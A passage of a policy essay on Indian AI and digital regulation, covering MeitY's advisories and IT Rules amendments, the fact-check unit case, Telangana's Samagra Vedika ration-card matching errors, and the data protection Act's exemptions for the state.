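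The distinction between advisories and rules may not last. On 30 March 2026 the ministry published draft amendments to the IT Rules. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) describes a new Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines. Compliance would become a condition of safe harbour. Until then, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026).

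SFLC.in, a digital rights organisation, objects that this would bypass the laying procedure. Parliament would receive Rule 3(4), but not the advisories the ministry later issued under it. If the rule had been in force in March 2024, a two-page letter could have made safe harbour depend on government permission to release a model, at least until a court intervened. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported on 22 August that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft. The ministry had apparently not done so by early December.

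This proposal supports Pattanaik's argument better than the op-ed's example does. In 2024 the ministry made a demand that it probably could not enforce, and it backed down. Under Rule 3(4), it could create an enforceable duty with even less procedure than it needs to make a rule.

### The February 2026 rules on synthetic media

The February 2026 amendments are delegated legislation. According to Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*, MeitY relied for them on its general power in section 87 and on two items in the list, one about blocking content and the other about "the guidelines to be observed by the intermediaries".

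The definition of "synthetically generated information" covers only computer-generated or computer-altered audio and visual material that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* notes that AI-generated text falls outside the definition. The definition therefore does not cover a chatbot's false written answer or a database entry that cancels a ration card.

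CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* sets out the main duties. Intermediaries whose services let people make or share synthetic media must use technical measures to prevent the unlawful kinds, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, forged documents and deceptive depictions of real people or events. They must prominently label all other synthetic media and embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They may not let anyone remove this metadata. The largest social media companies must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic content before it appears.

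The ministry shortened several deadlines at the same time. i4c.pages.dev's *IT Act & Rules*, an unofficial guide, lists the old and new limits:

| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court or government order to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, intimate images or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
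| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to much more than AI. According to the German broadcaster DW, the authorities can order the removal of content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. A platform ordered to remove a genuine news video has three hours to comply, just as it would for a deepfake. The ministry changed the conditions for online speech in general through amendments best known for labelling AI content. If the changes had been debated as a bill, members of Parliament could have voted separately on AI labelling and the removal deadline.

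Most of the criticism concerns these deadlines. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, warns that platforms with so little time for human review will rely on automated systems, which may remove parody, satire and political commentary. Smaller companies will struggle to pay for detection tools, and users will have little chance to challenge an order before the content disappears. (Singh's article, from August, describes the deadlines as proposals, although they had been in force since February.)

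Speed also affected the drafting. The ministry notified the amendments on 10 February and brought them into force on 20 February, which Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Client Alert Summary on SGI Amendments* (2026) called "an aggressive timeline". On 26 February, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two passages that cited India's code of criminal procedure but not the penal code, which defines the offences. The mistake was minor, but platforms had been legally bound by the faulty text for six days.

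In December the ministry returned to advisories. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on the 2nd that the ministry had asked platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users, along with the action taken and the alleged violation. This would help users, who can hardly contest an order they have never seen. But the ministry made this request in an advisory, although it put the three-hour deadline, which serves the authorities, into a binding rule.

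### The fact-check unit and the courts

The best-known MeitY rule to fail in court is a further amendment to the IT Rules, made on 6 April 2023. It required social media companies to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court.

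According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, the two judges disagreed on 31 January 2024. Justice G.S. Patel held that the amendment let the government decide what was true about its own affairs, and that companies afraid of losing safe harbour would remove material whose legality was merely uncertain. Justice Neela Gokhale thought the challenge was premature because it rested on fears of future misuse. The court referred the case to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar.

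The government set up the unit on 20 March, while the case was pending. The Supreme Court suspended it the next day, according to Majmudar & Partners' *Fact-check units*. On 20 September 2024 Chandurkar agreed with Patel on all points. According to Newslaundry's *Bombay High Court strikes down IT rules amendment* (2024), he found that the amendment was disproportionate and violated the constitutional guarantees of equality, free speech and personal liberty. The High Court formally struck the amendment down a few days later by two votes to one.

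The government appealed about 400 days late, but the Supreme Court excused the delay, according to Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal*. On 10 March 2026 the court agreed to hear the appeal before three judges but refused to suspend the High Court's decision. The amendment therefore remains void, and the court appears to have made no further ruling by early December.

The courts stopped this rule without help from Parliament, and the unit existed for only a day. But the judgment took more than 17 months, and other challenges have moved more slowly. Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, reports that on 11 September the same court indefinitely postponed two petitions against Sahyog, the government's portal for takedown notices.

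The case gives Pattanaik only partial support. The High Court's majority objected on constitutional grounds, which would have applied equally to a fact-check unit created by an Act. But it also held that the amendment went beyond the IT Act. Nobody can make that second objection to a statute, so an Act is harder to challenge, and people who fear government censorship may prefer a rule. The case is less reassuring for someone who has lost a welfare benefit, because a court can strike down a bad rule fairly easily but is much less likely to write a missing one.

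### Speed, and Acts that leave everything to rules

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the withdrawal of the March 2024 advisory as a sign of the government's "nimbleness and agility". This view has some merit, because a permission requirement in an Act would have stayed in force until Parliament amended it. Amending an Act can take significant time and resources, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Regarding IT Rules*. The February amendments also benefited from flexibility. The ministry's draft required a label covering 10 per cent of an image, but after consultation the final text required only a "prominent" one.

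In both cases, however, the changes eased requirements on technology companies, which have lawyers, trade associations and chief executives whose posts make the news. Families removed from a ration list have none of these, so a ministry that responds quickly to complaints is less likely to hear theirs and act on them.

Under the General Clauses Act, 1897, the ministry can withdraw a rule by the same method it used to make it, as Pattanaik says. It has used this power sparingly. It has repeatedly tightened the IT Rules, and it defended the fact-check amendment until a court struck it down, though it did withdraw an advisory. The risk of reversal matters most for rules that would restrain the government itself. If MeitY gave people a right to reasons for automated decisions, and departments then found the resulting appeals embarrassing, the ministry could remove the right with one notice in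 the Gazette.

An Act can leave almost everything to later rules, which is a harder problem for the op-ed. The IT Act did so for synthetic media. Parliament supplied a short phrase about guidelines for intermediaries, and MeitY used it to require labels, metadata and user declarations and to set three-hour deadlines. An AI Act that left the ministry to "prescribe" the duties of AI developers would repeat this arrangement.

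Such an Act could also have no effect until its rules are made, as happened with the data protection Act. PRS Legislative Research reports that ministries often miss the deadlines for making rules. Each ministry has to prepare a quarterly report on the rules it has not yet made, but these reports are not public. The Lok Sabha Committee on Subordinate Legislation has complained of a "casual and lackadaisical approach" among ministries, which tended to act only after the committee raised a case with them.

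Pattanaik's argument therefore depends on Parliament settling certain matters in the Act itself:

- who has duties under it, with government departments named alongside companies
- what a person can demand after a harmful decision, such as reasons, a fresh look by an official and an appeal
- which kinds of decision always count as serious, with a power for the ministry to add to the list but not to shorten it
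- who enforces the duties, and what happens to a body that ignores them
- the date on which the duties begin, so that they do not wait for a notification
- a statement that advisories cannot create legal duties.

The family in Telangana would most need the first two. MeitY cannot easily provide them through rules under the IT Act, because it may make rules only to carry out that Act, whose listed subjects include intermediaries, electronic signatures and cyber security, but not welfare decisions. This limit is a stronger reason for new legislation than the fact that rules are easy to reverse.

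The ministry could still decide the size of a label, the format of metadata and the tests for a detection tool. Takedown deadlines are harder to treat as technical details, because a cut from 36 hours to three can determine whether anyone at the platform reads an order before obeying it. The Act could require affirmative resolution for rules of that kind, and for any rule that narrows a right or exempts a public body. Such a rule would lapse unless both Houses voted for it.

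## A welfare algorithm in Telangana

The op-ed opens with the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow who lives in a slum in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana. Pattanaik writes that nobody explained the decision to her and that no law required an explanation or a review. India needs new law if that legal claim is right, but if existing law did require a review and officials ignored it, they could ignore a new Act too.

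A ration card lets an Indian household collect subsidised grain. The National Food Security Act, 2013, made the grain a legal entitlement, normally 5 kg a person each month, and left the states to decide which households qualify. By July 2026 Telangana had about 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026).

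### Bismillah Bee's ration card

In January 2024, Al Jazeera published the investigation that made the case known. The journalists Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav and the lawyer Divij Joshi spent more than a year on it, reporting from the field and filing requests under the Right to Information Act, according to *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025).

According to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, a summary by the investigation's own reporters, Bee had a ration card until the state deleted it in 2016. She applied for a new one and waited more than four years. In 2021 officials rejected her application because they said her husband owned a car. He had been a rickshaw puller and died of mouth cancer that year. With help from ASEEM, a Hyderabad charity, and the Human Rights Law Network, Bee found that the car belonged to a man with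 a similar name. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) gives the two names as Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali.

Officials eventually accepted that they had made a mistake, but then gave another reason for refusing her. By the time the investigation came out, she had gone without subsidised rations for more than seven years.

The op-ed's account therefore needs some correction. Bee did learn the reason for the 2021 refusal, and officials did reconsider it. But she had to find the error herself, and proving it did not get her a card. It is also unclear whether the car had anything to do with the loss of her original card in 2016.

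### How the software links records

Telangana started Samagra Vedika in 2016 and later extended it to welfare. It combines databases on pensions, land, houses, vehicles, electricity and water, so that officials can see all of the state's records on a household together. It is built on EntityMatch, a product of the private company Posidex Technologies. Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit the system and published a technical account of how such software works.

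Government departments record names, addresses and dates of birth in different ways, so a program that looked only for identical entries would miss many true matches. EntityMatch instead uses entity resolution, which estimates how likely it is that two records refer to the same person. The process has three stages:

1. Blocking. The software cleans the records and groups those that might match, to avoid comparing every record with every other. Telangana had more than 380 million records to work with.
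2. Comparison. It compares pairs of records within a group and gives each pair a score. A threshold determines how high the score must be to count as a match.
3. Clustering. It gathers all the records that seem to belong to one person or household.

The state's presentation to the World Bank suggests that the system compares name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, but only name and address appear in every database. The following example uses invented weights and scores to show why that matters.

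| Field | Weight | Similarity, two fields missing | Similarity, all fields present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (Syed Ali, Syed Hyder Ali) | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Address (same neighbourhood) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Date of birth | 0.25 | missing | 0 |
| Father's name | 0.15 | missing | 0 |
| Score | | 0.80 | 0.48 |

To calculate the score, the software multiplies each similarity by its weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight of the available fields. In the first case that is (0.34 + 0.14) ÷ 0.60, or 0.80. With a threshold of 0.75, the software treats the two men as one person if the vehicle register has only a name and address, and as two people if it also has dates of birth and fathers' names. The real system's design is secret and probably more complicated, but any such system has less information to compare when fields are missing.

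Both records in the example are accurate, but the link between them is mistaken. The data protection Act's right of correction might not have helped Bee much, because her husband's record contained nothing false.

Whoever sets the threshold has to choose between two kinds of error. A low threshold catches more car owners who have spelled their names differently, but it also wrongly matches more strangers with one another. A high threshold does the opposite. Amnesty International argues that a state that buys such a system to save money has an incentive to set the threshold low. Telangana's presentation to the World Bank put savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later.

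### A small error rate in a large population

Even if a threshold rarely causes the software to confuse two people, it can harm many when a state applies it to everyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software checks 10 million households, of which 5 per cent are ineligible. It flags 95 per cent of the ineligible households and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the eligible ones.

| Illustrative figures | Ineligible households | Eligible households | Total |
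|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 500,000 | 9,500,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 475,000 | 95,000 | 570,000 |
| Not flagged | 25,000 | 9,405,000 | 9,430,000 |

The software wrongly flags only one eligible household in a hundred, but one in six of the households it flags is eligible. At Telangana's average of just over three people per card, about 300,000 eligible people would lose their food. The proportion of flagged households that are eligible rises as the number of ineligible households on the rolls falls. If only 1 per cent of households were ineligible, the software would flag 95,000 of them and 99,000 eligible ones, so just over half of the flagged households would be eligible.

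Jayesh Ranjan, Telangana's senior official for information technology, gave the state's main defence of the system to South First in January 2024. He said the algorithm filtered out up to 95 per cent of spurious applications, compared with 84 per cent before. If he meant the share of spurious applications that it caught, his figure corresponds to the 475,000 in the table and does not cover the 95,000. Ranjan added that officials made "personalised verifications" when the system overlooked genuine beneficiaries, and that Al Jazeera had highlighted only "a single case".

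The same arithmetic also supports a human check, because the software has narrowed 10 million households to 570,000. At ten visits a day each, 1,000 inspectors could see them all in 57 working days. That is a lot of work, but much less than visiting every household, and it would let the state keep most of the savings without taking food from people who qualify for it.

### Cancellations and re-checks

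The most widely quoted figure for Telangana is 1.9 million ration cards cancelled under central government directives of 2016. It comes from a Supreme Court of India order in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022). Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* puts the total at 2.1 million (a lakh is 100,000). S Q Masood, the ASEEM activist who brought the case, told South First that the state had admitted to deleting 2 million cards and that 1 million people had since applied again.

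These totals are hard to reconcile with the state's other figures. According to The News Minute's *Telangana govt to issue new ration cards to all eligible families*, the civil supplies minister said that the area had 9.17 million cards before Telangana became a state in 2014, and 9.0 million in December 2024. That net fall of under 200,000 is far smaller than the 1.9 million cancellations, so the state may also have issued many cards or counted them differently.

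Not all the cancellations were mistakes. In Hyderabad the state rejected about 163,000 cards between 2016 and 2022. The district's civil supplies officer said in *Cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified* that the households had four-wheeled vehicles or paid a lot of property tax. Masood replied that the algorithm would merge two people with the same name in the same locality, and that officials had not properly inquired about vehicles or tax. Both accounts could be true of different households.

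The Reporters' Collective says that Telangana wrongly denied food to more than 15,000 people. That count can include only errors that somebody found, so dividing it by 1.9 million, which gives less than 1 per cent, is a poor way to estimate the error rate. An estimate would require dividing the errors by the number of cases that officials re-examined.

Results from individual re-checks vary widely. Parasa (2024), a fact-check of a viral rumour, found that the state cancelled 95,040 cards in Medchal district in 2016 and later restored about 983, apparently in the same district. If so, officials reversed about 1 per cent of the cancellations. In the northern state of Haryana, a similar family database led officials to stop pensions for 63,353 people. The state's chief minister admitted that 44,050 of them, or 70 per cent, were eligible, according to The Reporters' Collective.

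The gap may reflect how easily people could disprove the errors, rather than software in Haryana that was 70 times worse. Many pensioners there had lost their money because the database listed them as dead, which they could disprove by appearing in person. One 102-year-old man held a mock wedding procession to show that he was alive. A family in Medchal had to prove six years later that it had been poor enough in 2016, which was harder, and some families had presumably moved or given up.

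The state does have a reason to check eligibility. PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* cites an estimate that the share of ineligible people in the ration system rose from 29 per cent in 2004-05 to 37 per cent in 2011-12. The food security law caps how many people each state can cover, so a rich household with a card may be taking a poor household's place. The in-person checks that Samagra Vedika replaced also had a reputation for corruption.

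Other governments have reached the same conclusion. According to The Pioneer's *Centre may issue more ration cards after ineligible holders removed*, the central food ministry has flagged 85.1 million people in government records as ineligible, including owners of four-wheeled vehicles, and the states have removed 22.1 million. The Pioneer's *41.41 lakh fake ration cards deleted in 2025* reports that 4.1 million cards were deleted across India that year.

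### The Supreme Court's intervention

Masood first challenged the cancellations in a public-interest petition to the Telangana High Court. The court dismissed the petition in March 2021 because the state had lifted its pandemic lockdown, which had no bearing on whether the cancellations were lawful. He appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the state had given the card holders no hearing.

On 27 April 2022 Justices L. Nageswara Rao and B.R. Gavai ordered Telangana to verify every cancelled card in the field. They told it to consider complaints from card holders without undue delay, and told the state's chief secretary to set out what checks, if any, officials had made before cancelling. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) takes its title from the judges' remarks in court. The judges also reminded the state that people who depend on rations were not engaged in "luxury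 litigation". According to The News Minute's *Should be cautious, SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*, they noted that the state had considered 17 parameters.

The order came about six years after the cancellations began. It did not restore any cards during the checks or set a general rule about automated decisions. The remark about verification would have been such a rule, but it does not appear in the written order.

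Bee and at least four other women brought their own cases in the High Court. In November 2023 the court held that two of them were eligible for rations. Those two still had to wait, because the state was not yet issuing new cards.

Courts still deal with these problems one at a time. The Wire's *SC says those excluded under SIR entitled to certain benefits* reports that in July 2026 the Supreme Court considered an order by West Bengal's food department that had made a man struck off the electoral roll fear losing his ration card. The judges observed, once again orally, that people in his position remained entitled to rations.

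### The rights that already existed

Several parts of Indian law bear on Pattanaik's claim that nothing required an explanation or a second look:

| Protection | Source | Weakness in a case like Bee's |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing before losing a benefit | Natural justice, the rules of fair procedure that courts apply to official decisions | The person usually has to go to court after the loss |
| Reasons for a decision | Right to Information Act, 2005, section 4(1)(d) | No fine for a department that gives none |
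| A complaint to a district officer, with an appeal to the State Food Commission | National Food Security Act, sections 15 and 16 | Written mainly with the distribution of grain in mind |
| A field check before deletion | Central government advice to the states | Not binding |

Natural justice, the oldest of these protections, normally requires an Indian authority to tell people the case against them and hear their answer before it takes away something they are entitled to. This rule clearly applied to 1.9 million existing cards. It gives less protection to people applying for a new card, who have not yet received the benefit and may be refused without a hearing.

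The information law also covers refusals. Section 4(1)(d) requires every public authority to give reasons for its administrative decisions to the people they affect, even if nobody asks. The reason "Your husband owns a car" arguably meets that requirement, but it does not tell the applicant which car, whose name is on the registration, or that a computer made the connection. The Act fines officers who mishandle requests for information, but it does not fine departments for failing to volunteer their reasons.

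The Food Security Act requires each district to have a grievance officer who can enforce entitlements. An official who ignores that officer's recommendation without good cause can be fined up to 5,000 rupees. The procedure works well for someone whose ration shop hands over too little rice, but it is harder to use for someone the state has struck off the list, because the department can reply that a household outside the list has no entitlement to enforce. The better reading of the Act is probably that a wrongly excluded household remains entitled, but a widow with no lawyer would have had to make that argument herself.

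The requirement to look again at suspect cases was the weakest. In *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to e-KYC* (2024), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution said it had "advised" the states to verify each suspect case, including by field visits, before deleting a card. It added that a 2015 control order made the states responsible for reviewing the lists. In an earlier answer, *Fake Ration Card Holders in the Country* (2022), the ministry said that breaches of the order can be punished. But the order gives that power to the states, which are unlikely to punish their own food departments.

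Telangana had also told its officials to check applications. In June 2021, the year it refused Bee, the state began to process 497,000 pending ration card applications. Local revenue inspectors were to verify the applicants' data against the eligibility criteria and then recommend new cards, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana govt to begin processing of pending ration card applications* (2021). But officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective that in practice they rejected anyone the algorithm classified as rich, because "people lie and hide their wealth".

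Journalists had similar trouble with the information law. It lets an authority withhold trade secrets, but only after considering whether the public interest justifies releasing them. Amnesty International found that the authority did not consider the public interest and said only that the private company "had rights" over the code and data. One senior official offered Tapasya a demonstration of Samagra Vedika, but it was a fast slide show that she could not record or copy.

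So the sentence in the op-ed is wrong as written. Indian law required reasons, it required a hearing before cancellation, and from April 2022 a Supreme Court order required every cancelled card to be reviewed. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) also overstates the lack of regulation when it uses the phrase "regulatory vacuum".

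Much of what went wrong was a failure to follow existing law, but the law also lacked some protections. No statute required an official to confirm a computer match before the state cut off a family's rations, or required the state to keep supplying them during a dispute. India also does not require anyone to assess an AI system's effects before using it (Global Voices, *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question*, 2026).

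### What an AI Act could add

A new Act could turn these general principles into duties that are easy to check, such as sending a letter before cutting off someone's rations. A grievance officer could find out in an afternoon whether the department sent the letter, while a court can take years to decide whether someone had a fair hearing.

California's food-assistance programme, CalFresh, offers a model for what that letter should say. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), counties there must send a notice explaining the legal basis whenever they approve, refuse, reduce or end a household's benefits. An Indian notice would also need to identify the record behind the decision. If the letter had said that the department had found a car registered to Syed Hyder Ali, Bee could have replied at once that this was not her husband.

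Legislators would also have to decide whether the state or the family bears the loss while a match is being checked. At present, the state stops the food first, and the family goes hungry while gathering evidence. If rations continued until an official had confirmed the match, the state would lose some grain to ineligible households but would have a good reason to check quickly. *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) similarly calls for explicit statutory remedies for excluded people before India fully enforces facial recognition in food distribution.

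An Act would also have to name one office that must answer for decisions about a family's welfare benefits, whoever wrote the software or supplied the data. When Masood asked how accurate Samagra Vedika was, the civil supplies department sent him to the information technology department, and Posidex did not give him a satisfactory answer. The national food minister has stressed that the central government only flags names and the states delete them.

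Outside scrutiny would need legal backing too. Amnesty International spent a year trying to test EntityMatch with fabricated records but gave up because access cost too much. Sambhav, who met the same secrecy in Haryana, argues that courts, regulators and independent experts should be able to audit any code used to decide what people are entitled to.

The central government could achieve some of this without an AI Act by amending the 2015 control order to make field checks compulsory, probably sooner than Parliament could pass a statute. But that order covers only food, and Telangana also uses Samagra Vedika for other welfare schemes. Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir have built comparable systems. With a general law, the government would not have to write the same protection separately for pensions, housing and farm loans. The EU AI Act is a general law, and it treats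 software that decides who qualifies for public benefits as high-risk.

A law limited to AI could miss much of the problem. Rebelo describes a payment system for rural workers that matches names so strictly that a one-letter difference between a job card and an Aadhaar record can hold up wages. Samagra Vedika had the opposite fault and confused two men because it matched them too loosely. Strict matching needs no machine learning, so a narrow definition of AI would exclude the payment system, though the worker is just as badly off. Protection that applied to any automated decision about a benefit would cover both systems.

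None of these duties would have made Telangana issue new ration cards. South First's *No bribes, no brokers* reports that the state began distributing them on a large scale only in 2025, after what its civil supplies minister called an 11-year wait. By July 2026 Telangana had about 1.5 million more cards than in December 2024. Some of the families who received them had probably qualified for years, and even a perfect matching system would not have got them rations any sooner.

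## The same duties for the state and for business

Pattanaik's most distinctive demand is for an Act that holds "the state to the same standard as business". Bismillah Bee's case shows why someone would want such a law, but the phrase could mean any of three things:

- Identical duties: the same sections apply, word for word, to a food department and a bank.
- Equivalent duties: a person gets the same protection against both, though the law may use different means for a public body.
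- Stricter duties: the state owes people more than a company does, because they cannot take a ration card application to a competitor.

If the state and businesses have the same duties, drafters who want to spare a department have to write an exemption that anyone can read. But much of the law on companies assumes a market in which customers can refuse terms they dislike, and a family that depends on subsidised rice cannot refuse the state's terms. Fines also work differently, because a penalty paid by a central ministry under India's data protection Act would stay within the central government. It would go into the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account.

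Holding the state only to the same duties as business could even lower the standard it must meet now. Indian public bodies already have to respect the constitutional right to equality, give reasons for administrative decisions and answer information requests. Most private companies have none of these duties to the people they turn away. An Act that gave both the same duties would need a clause preserving the state's existing obligations.

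Equivalent duties avoid these problems. The law could require a department that does not need consent to tell people which records it used, and a regulator could order the department to restore a benefit and pay the arrears instead of fining it. But a drafter can call almost any exemption an adaptation of a duty. A useful test is whether a person would be worse off because a department made the decision instead of a company.

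Adams and colleagues argue for stricter duties on the state because a government using AI exercises public power. Some private decisions also leave people with little choice, such as when a delivery platform suspends a driver who has no other income. That is a good reason to extend some of the stricter duties to powerful companies, but it does not weaken the case for applying them to the state.

Pattanaik's wording fits identical or equivalent duties, while the Telangana case supports stricter duties for the state. An Act could combine these approaches by setting a common minimum for everyone and adding duties for public bodies. The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act does roughly this. Article 26 sets duties for any organisation that uses a high-risk system, meaning one whose use the Act lists as serious enough for strict rules. Article 27 requires an impact assessment mainly from public bodies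 and private providers of public services. Article 49 requires public authorities, but not private users, to register their use of high-risk systems.

### The data protection Act as a precedent

India has already tried to cover the state and companies in one law. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, from the Ministry of Law and Justice, puts its main duties on the "data fiduciary", any person who decides why and how to process personal data. Its definition of "person" includes the State, so a food department starts with the same duties as a shopping app. It must keep personal data secure and deal with complaints. If it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects someone, it must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent.

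The accuracy duty could help in a case like Bee's, because a household profile that lists one family's car as another's is inaccurate even if every record used to build it is correct.

The duties of the state and of companies first differ over consent, which a company normally needs. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (2023) explained before the law passed that the state may not need consent when it processes data for permits, licences, benefits and services. Section 7 of the Act lets a department use data that a person earlier agreed to let the state use for another benefit, or data in any government database that the central government has notified. It also covers any function of the state under any law. In the Act's example, a pregnant woman enrols for maternity benefits, and the government may use her details to work out whether she qualifies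 for other benefits.

This is reasonable up to a point. A welfare office could not check incomes if applicants could refuse, and linked records can also identify people who are missing out on benefits. The 2025 rules, reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Second Schedule*, set standards the state must follow when it processes data for benefits. But sections 11 and 12 of the Act give the rights to see and correct data only to people who consented to its use. If a department takes a family's details from another government database without asking, the family appears to have neither right. The family can still complain to the department, and then to the Data Protection Board, the new regulator.

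The exemptions in section 17 go much further:

| Provision | Whom it covers | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 17(1)(c) | Anyone processing data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence or a breach of any law | Nearly all duties and rights, except general responsibility for compliance and the duty to keep data secure |
| 17(2)(a) | Any state agency the central government names, on grounds such as security or public order | The whole Act |
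| 17(2)(b) | Research, archiving and statistics that do not lead to a decision about a particular person | The whole Act, if the work follows set standards |
| 17(4) | All state bodies | The duty to erase data, and the duty to correct it where no decision about the person depends on it |
| 17(5) | Any body or class of bodies the central government names | Any provision the government chooses |

If the government names an agency under section 17(2)(a), the agency does not have to give notice, the people in its files have no rights under the Act, and the Board has no jurisdiction. ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) fairly calls this a "regulatory vacuum". Someone could still sue under the Constitution, but would first have to find out what the agency had done.

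Section 17(1)(c) may matter more for welfare. *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026) discusses it as an exemption for policing and points out that no official has to show that the processing is necessary. The section also covers a "contravention of any law", which need not be a crime. A food department could argue that it matches databases to detect households that hold ration cards in breach of the rules. If a court accepted this, the accuracy duty would no longer apply to the kind of system that most needs it.

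Anandan reads the law as one that "can be switched off". For five years, the government can use section 17(5) to grant exemptions. There is a case for such a power, because parts of a new law may prove unworkable and the government may need to suspend them quickly, but the section does not require it to identify any such problem. The government also chooses how long each exemption lasts, so one issued in the final week could continue for years. Companies as well as departments can be exempted, and section 17(3) allows lighter duties for start-ups.

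### The timetable and the court challenge

The government brought the Digital Personal Data Protection Act into force in stages. Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* sets out most of the timetable, and The Hindu (2025) reported the change to the Right to Information Act.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The definitions, the Data Protection Board and an amendment to the Right to Information Act |
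| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, which help people give and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | Notice, consent, security, breach reporting and the rules on processing by the state |

According to IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era*, Vaishnaw wanted to shorten the transition, but in October 2026 Anandan still gave the date as May 2027. The op-ed described the Act as "up and running", so this was true of little besides the regulator. If the government's five-year power to issue exemptions also starts in May 2027, it will last until May 2032.

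The amendment to the information law took effect 18 months before the duties on people's data. Previously, an official could withhold personal information if it had no relation to public activity or if releasing it would needlessly invade someone's privacy, unless the larger public interest justified its release. The official can now withhold any "information which relates to personal information". Anandan concludes that citizens can no longer find out what the state holds about them, which is somewhat too strong, because another section of the information law still allows disclosure where the public interest outweighs the harm. But an official asked for a list of cancelled ration cards now has an easy reason to refuse, because the list contains names.

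Venkatesh Nayak, a transparency activist, challenged the amendment and several of the exemptions in the Supreme Court on 2 February 2026. The Reporters' Collective, which helped expose the problems with Samagra Vedika, later filed its own petition. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), the main complaint about section 17 is that it permits surveillance without safeguards or review. On 16 February the court asked the government to respond, refused to suspend the Act and referred the case to a larger bench.

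According to Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026), Nayak argues that the amendment breaches the constitutional guarantee of equality by "treating unequals equally", because it gives officials with public duties the same privacy as ordinary citizens. A law that applies equally to everyone can thus favour the state.

Three judges heard the petitioners on 7 August, when the government had not yet filed its reply. Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether the law could ban the disclosure of personal information outright or had to take "a proportionate approach", according to Roy's *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* The judges' reported questions were about the information law, so the court could strike down the amendment and leave section 17 as it is. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reports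 that on 27 October the court asked the government to respond to a new request to suspend the disputed provisions. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) gives 17 November as the next hearing date. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

In August the court agreed to hear a separate petition by A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament, against the Delhi police. Anandan reports that it challenges their use of live facial recognition, smart glasses and fingerprint collection on protesters at Jantar Mantar, the capital's main protest site. Two private companies allegedly store the data. Once the data protection Act takes full effect, the police could invoke section 17(1)(c) by saying that they collect such data to prevent or detect offences, and almost none of the Act would then apply.

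### How other governments treat their own systems

Like many other countries, India asks more of companies than of the state. Adams and colleagues found that 58% of the 135 countries in GIRAI have a framework on AI transparency, more than for any other topic. Only 18%, or about 24 countries, require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any topic. Just 13 countries in the Global South have either a framework or a government initiative on such disclosure. They include Pakistan and Viet Nam but not India.

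However, India is one of the 35 countries that lost marks in the index for using AI systems with unacceptable risks. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, and other categories include social scoring and misuse in criminal justice. The researchers recorded whether a government had deployed such a system, not how much damage it caused, so the finding cannot show whether India's conduct was worse than the other 34 countries'.

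Several of those countries have good rules on paper, including Canada and the Netherlands, which Adams and colleagues hold up as models of disclosure. A public register does not stop a government from using a harmful system, so people also need a way to challenge what the system does.

India's AI Governance Guidelines do not close this gap. *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Internet Freedom Foundation, 2026) notes that the guidelines recommend no independent oversight of government AI in welfare or law enforcement. It adds that relying on existing law leaves people to gather their own evidence of discrimination, and that many will not know a computer has profiled them.

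### Duties a public body could bear

Working models exist for each of the main duties, though no single country offers all of them:
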